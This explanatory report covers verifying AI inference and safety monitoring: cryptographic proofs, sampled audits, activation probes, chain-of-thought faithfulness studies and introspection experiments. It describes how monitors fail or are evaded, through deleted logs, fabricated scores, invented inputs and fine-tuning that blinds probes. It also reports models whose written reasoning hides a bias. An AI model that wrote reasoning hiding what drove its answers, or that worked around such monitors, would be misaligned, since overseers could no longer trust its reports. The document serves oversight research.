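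*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary hosting software, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

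Maverick is much closer in size than GPT-2 to the models people use every day, but the proof covers less than a customer might expect. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that by default FlashProve checks only one token, which must be the model's first choice after the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token in the answer to a looser standard. Most services choose tokens at random, and neither setting checks whether the host did this in the agreed way.

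Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole answer, including the random choices and where the model stopped. It handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but Solberg has tested it only on models of about 30 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. A single processor core can check that proof in 19 seconds. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running them. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models.

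Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary hosting software rounds differently from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Its answers aren't necessarily worse, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard exams. The host has to serve the whole-number version to customers, because a proof about that version doesn't verify answers from the original.

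*FlashProve-Next* proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation instead, allowing for rounding. This would let hosts keep their usual software. The guarantee is weaker because, at the default settings, a host could skip almost half of the work on every answer and still pass. The full procedure has also been slow so far, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

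### Hiding test tokens in a private prompt

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) verify inference without proofs. They start from methods that already let a host run a model on a prompt it can't read. In the method they timed, two servers each receive a scrambled share of the prompt and compute the answer together. Neither can read the prompt unless they pool their shares.

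The customer hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt, then compares the scores the servers return for them with the genuine model's scores, which a trusted party has already computed. The servers can't tell which tokens are tests, so they can't run the genuine model only on those. The rest of the prompt is processed without using the test tokens, so they don't affect the answer.

The comparison detects even small changes to a model. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale. An 8-bit copy of the model, which text-based tests often miss, differed by at least 3,499, and a model with one extra training step differed by at least 471.

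A host might still skip a few tokens and hope that none of them was a test. In a second version, the customer therefore adds one of 100 faint patterns to the prompt's tokens and checks that it can recognise the pattern in what comes back, which it can do about 99 percent of the time. If that figure applies to each token separately, requiring a match on all 128 tokens of a prompt would reject an honest host about 72 percent of the time. The customer would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would make it easier for a dishonest host to skip tokens undetected.

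On Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, this version took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100. It was about 15 times faster than zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, which took six minutes for one token and ten hours for 100. It was still more than 2,000 times slower than the unprotected H100 in Cai and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different hardware and a different model.

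The check adds little overhead only if the customer already accepts the overhead of keeping the prompt private. It also requires public weights and servers that don't collude.

### Proving only a sample of requests

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by proving very few requests. They assume that the host cheats to make money, that cheating is worthwhile only if it affects at least 10 percent of requests, and that the host can't recognise an auditor before answering.

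For every request, the host records the scores from which it chose each token and sends the customer a commitment to them. An auditor poses as a customer and, after receiving the answer, asks the host to prove how far its recorded scores are from those of the genuine model at full precision. Small differences are normal, but too many large ones suggest that the host used a different model.

This test often misses a quantized model. It caught between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of answers from 8-bit versions of the four models tested, and between 42 and 99 percent of answers from smaller models. Guo and colleagues therefore plan for a detection rate of 1 percent. If a tenth of requests are altered, each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the host. By the usual spot-check calculation, 3,000 audits have a 95 percent chance of exposing it at least once.

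In that calculation, a single failure counts as proof of cheating. To protect honest hosts, Guo and colleagues would allow three failures among each day's 3,000 audits. This lowers the chance of catching the cheat to about 35 percent a day, but the chance over a week is still about 95 percent.

Recording the scores slowed the host by 1 percent or less. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one, but so few requests are audited that the total overhead is small. For these measurements, the prototype ran the model a second time inside an Intel TDX enclave, one of the protected environments that the TEE.fail attack broke into, instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. The published tests therefore show that the sampling and the comparison of scores work, but not how much overhead a cryptographic version would add.

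### Whether proofs will become cheap enough

Proofs have become much cheaper. A researcher's notice from May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), put the usual cost at more than 1,000 times that of ordinary inference and reported a tenfold improvement for GPT-2. Six months later, FlashProve and Sable were below 100 times on far larger models. (The two can't be compared directly, because Solberg measured Sable against its own whole-number software.)

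A host can keep this overhead manageable by proving only a sample of requests. If it proved one request in every thousand, and each proved request took 72 times the normal computation, its total computation would increase by about 7 percent.

Attestation and recomputation still require far less computation than proofs. Attestation can slow a host by only a few percent. Faster chips will help all three methods, so proofs can catch up only if the computation they need, relative to ordinary inference, falls by a factor of perhaps 50 or more. Better mathematics might achieve that, but proofs will probably remain the most computationally demanding option for some time.

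Cryptographic proofs work where the other methods don't, such as at a bank that owns its server and won't show anyone its prompts. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help verify that developers are complying with limits on the pace of AI development. In such cases, a high computational overhead may be acceptable.

Relying on a cryptographic proof still means trusting the mathematics and the code. Wang notes that NanoZK would not be secure against a quantum computer. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but Anthropic does not promise that the program matches the protocol exactly.

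### What a proof covers

A valid proof ties an output to the committed weights and one input. The commitment does not show whether those weights are safe or which model they belong to. If the model is open-weight, anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the published file. If it is closed, somebody has to link the commitment to weights that people have examined. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes this as a promising use, since an auditor could confirm that the running model is the one outside evaluators tested.

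The input to a proven run may be invented. For example, a bank could prove a genuine run on a harmless question that no employee asked. An AI agent's input also includes results from web searches and other tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest provider could fabricate those results, and that existing systems prove only the model's calculation.

A proof also can't show that no other runs took place. The bank's monitor is usually a model too, so the bank could in principle prove that the monitor scored a particular conversation as harmless. But like spot checks, proofs would miss any conversation that the bank left out of its records.

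A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but the answer may still be false. This applies, for example, to a model's statement that it did not notice it was being tested.

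## Reports about a model's internal state

An answer reveals little about how the model reached it. The developer may also want to know whether the model detected signs of fraud in a request, or whether its answer depended on something it didn't mention. This requires a report on what happened inside the model.

Suppose the bank's server sends the developer one line about a request, "monitor score 0.02". Scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means the request resembles fraud. The developer needs to know whether the score came from the right model and the right request, whether the bank has left out other requests, and whether this one was really harmless.

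### Four kinds of report

The most detailed report would contain the raw activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied the open-weight model OLMo 3 32B, which computes 5,120 numbers per token at the end of each of its 64 layers. A request of 1,000 tokens produces more than 300 million numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

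A monitor can reduce the activations to a single score. The simplest type is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds the results and converts the total to a score. Researchers choose the multipliers by training the probe on examples that people have labeled, for instance as fraudulent or harmless requests.

With only three activations, the multipliers might be 0.5, −2 and 0.8. If a request produces the activations 1, 3 and 2, the total is 0.5 − 6 + 1.6 = −3.9. The usual conversion then gives 0.02:

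*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))*

Probes began as a tool for studying models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned them into safety monitors, which often detect a problem earlier and with less computation than a program that reads the text.

The server could also send the chain of reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or a self-report, such as the model's reply when asked whether it suspected a test. Both are text, like the answer.

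### Recomputing the score

A developer with the weights, the prompt and the answer can check the bank's score by running the model over the same text, taking the activations from the layer the monitor uses, and applying the probe. Rounding may change the result slightly, perhaps to 0.021. A result of 0.64 would mean something was wrong. The bank might have used a different model or an old version of the monitor, or somebody might have made up the reported score.

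The developer can check raw activations in the same way. It can also test whether its model would have written a given chain of reasoning or self-report, using the same methods as for any other output. Both checks require the complete input, including standing instructions, earlier messages and search results, because all of these affect the activations. The developer must still trust the bank's claim that an employee sent the request.

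If the prompt is private, the developer cannot rerun the model to check the score. Raw activations would not help, because checking them also requires the prompt. The developer would need either an attestation that approved software calculated the score or a cryptographic proof of the calculation.

Recomputation also fails if the operator has fine-tuned the model and kept the new weights private. For example, a bank might fine-tune an open-weight model to teach it the bank's procedures. The developer's copy would then produce different activations, even if the bank reported everything honestly. If the bank shares the new weights, the developer can recompute the score.

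But the monitor may no longer work on the altered model. Suppose a request for help with fraud produces the activations 4, 1 and 5 in the original model, for a probe total of 4 and a score of 0.98. After fine-tuning, the same request might produce 5, 4 and 2, for a total of −3.9 and a score of 0.02. A new probe might still detect the fraud from the first activation, which was only 1 for the harmless request. The old probe misses it, and a developer who repeats the calculation will also get 0.02.

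*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made existing probes less accurate. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there. The loss depended on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Probes for private information lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning on privacy, while safety fine-tuning had comparatively little effect on probes for whether a model refuses a request.

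Other results are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes often still worked after a developer had trained a model to follow instructions. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy after further training if they read the activations at the text itself. Probes that read them where the model forms its answer carried over only partly, and for one Gemma model hardly at all on one set of texts. A developer therefore has to retest its monitor on each altered version of the model.

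### Requests the developer never hears about

A bank that accurately reports 0.02 for one request may have left out a hundred others.

Games largely avoid this problem. Riot doesn't have to search for missing shots in Valorant, because a shot has no effect on the match until the server accepts it.

A model's answer, by contrast, is useful as soon as someone reads it. An employee who gets the bank's model to help disguise a payment can copy the answer and delete the log entry, and the advice will still work. The developer's servers don't have to accept the answer first, so the developer has no chance to reject it or even count it.

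Checking more of the reported requests doesn't reveal the ones the bank left out. If the model answers 10,000 requests in a day and the bank deletes the reports for the 12 that scored above 0.9, the developer could recompute all 9,988 remaining scores, find every one correct, and wrongly conclude that nobody had tried anything suspicious.

Two partial remedies exist for requests missing from the log. The exact replay that Cankaya proposes might expose a missing request if it shared a batch with recorded ones and changed their rounding. With a closed model, the developer can also release the key to the weights only to attested software that records every request. The employee then can't use that model outside the log without breaking the hardware's protection, although the bank could still fail to send the log. This second remedy doesn't work for open-weight models, because their weights are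 available without a key.

A customer who rents a model from a hosting company knows which requests they sent and can look for them in the host's log. Missing requests are harder to detect at the bank, where the only people who know about them may be the ones who deleted them.

### How far to trust a monitor's score

A score can be wrong about the request even after the developer has recomputed it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on real ones of different kinds. On average, the probes had a more than 91 percent chance of scoring a random high-stakes conversation above a random ordinary one. Medium-sized language models that read the text did about as well but needed far more computation.

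These results are good for such a simple method, but they still allow many mistakes. The researchers recommend using probes to pick out conversations for a more thorough check. A score of 0.02 doesn't mean that the request has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent, because that chance depends partly on how common fraud is at the bank, which may differ greatly from how common it was in the training examples.

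### What written reasoning leaves out

A written chain of reasoning is easier to understand than a score, but it may omit what determined the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such omissions by asking models pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one example it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere.

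The model was asked 200 times whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answer is yes, but it said no 126 times. In one of these answers, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each of its arguments looks plausible by itself, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and then found a reason.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of the two questions and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the order of the names might also have changed which facts a model recalled, even if the model had no bias towards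 one answer. However, the researchers could partly detect the bias in the activations before the model had begun its reasoning.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, presents a more optimistic view. Researchers gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers that a model could hardly guess, so a correct answer meant that it had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that required several steps.

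The models often didn't mention the easy clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues too complicated to use without written working, the researchers found only three in which a model might have left out both its working and any mention of the clue. They also gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly classified 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that hadn't.

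The two studies are compatible. A model can favour "no" without writing out its reasoning, but needs written reasoning to solve a complicated clue, so that reasoning is probably better evidence of an elaborate plan than of a small bias. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time. The prompt may also have made the models mention clues more often.

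In the bank's case, the source of the information may also matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as when an AI agent looks up someone's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

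For the answers that followed the preference, the researchers then counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to do so. All 15 models stated it less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. Two language models that judged the reasoning gave different absolute rates but agreed on the main pattern. AI agents that read customers' files for a bank would get much of their information through tools.

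### Asking the model about itself

To test a self-report, researchers need to know what was happening inside the model. Anthropic first published experiments of this kind in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method, called concept injection:

1. The researcher records a model's activations when it reads "Tell me about dust" and subtracts its average activations for the same request with other words. The difference represents "dust".
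2. The researcher tells the model that somebody may inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, the researcher adds the "dust" numbers to one layer while the model reads the question and answers it. In control trials, the researcher adds nothing.

The model succeeded if it reported an injection and named the right concept. It had to report the injection before using the concept word, so it couldn't work out the concept by reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the most effective layer and strength. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 control trials. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

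In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation. The model normally described the word as an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

But the model usually missed injections, even when they affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it reported detecting nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that many details in the successful answers may be invented.

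A "no" from such a model is weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose a model reports one injection in five and never raises a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, it would answer "yes" 10 times and "no" 90 times, and 40 of those 90 trials would have contained an injection. A "no" therefore lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to about 44 percent.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. The Qwen model reported 53.9 percent of injections at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

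In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the models were actually detecting an injection. In some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, one Llama and one Qwen, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. The researchers conclude that a general sensitivity to anything odd could explain these results, but they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection.

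Smaller models did worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. No model did better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements. A linear probe on the same activations detected the changes with 75 percent accuracy in one model and 95.8 percent in another. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when its activations had been altered.

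*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected pattern that represents pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the model formed its answer. Yet the model reported the pattern no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the pattern without error. Models may therefore be able to learn to report particular internal events, but a developer would have to test this for each kind of event.

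The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Rubin and colleagues altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered at the chance rate of 11.1 percent. By the end of its basic training, the model got 89.6 percent right. When they altered the activations at a later layer, the model got only 37.7 percent right.

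A probe could locate some of the changes even in an untrained network, so the model may have succeeded because the changes were easy to find. Rubin and colleagues caution that this success doesn't show a wider ability to report on internal computation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving a Llama model a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, although the document raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

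Ferrara concludes that people who oversee AI models should check the models' statements against the models' activations. A developer that can rerun the request can compute the activations itself for this check. Otherwise, it depends on the bank for both the statements and the activations.

### Why no rulebook settles the matter

A game's server can settle a dispute about a player's health because the game's rules define health as a number and specify how each hit changes it. No comparable rule specifies which activations count as suspecting a test. Without such a rule, researchers created facts they could check. Lindsey knew which concepts had been put into the model, and METR knew which problems came with a clue. In ordinary use, nobody has planted a concept or clue, so the developer has no known answer to compare with the model's report.

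Recomputation also can't show whether a model's arguments explain its answers. If the developer reruns Gemini on the questions about the river and the salt flat with the same random numbers, it should get the same two incompatible arguments, which would confirm only that the model wrote them.

Researchers also disagree about what an accurate self-report would have to show. Lindsey requires the report to be correct and to depend on the internal state through a route inside the model. The model should also register the state before describing it, though Lindsey had no direct evidence that it did. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large. Its reports might always be right, but few people would call this introspection. Such a program might be enough for a developer who only wants a reliable alarm,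 but it isn't enough for one who wants to know why the model gave an answer.

### What a score of 0.02 is worth

If the developer holds the input, it can run the request through the bank's version of the model and apply the monitor. If it also gets a score of about 0.02, the reported score is correct for that model and that text, whether or not the bank is honest. The developer can then read the request and judge whether the monitor correctly classified it as harmless. It still can't tell what other requests the bank received.

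**If the developer holds only an attestation**, it can conclude that approved software calculated 0.02 for some request. This assumes that the attestation covers the model's weights and the monitor, and that nobody has broken the hardware's protection. The developer can't read the request, so it must rely on how well the monitor performed in earlier tests. If the bank has fine-tuned the model, those tests need to have been run on the fine-tuned version.

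**If the developer holds neither**, it has only a number that the bank chose to send. Such scores can still help an honest bank find faults. For example, if every request scores exactly 0.02, the monitor has probably stopped working. But a bank that wants to hide something can send 0.02 whatever the request was.
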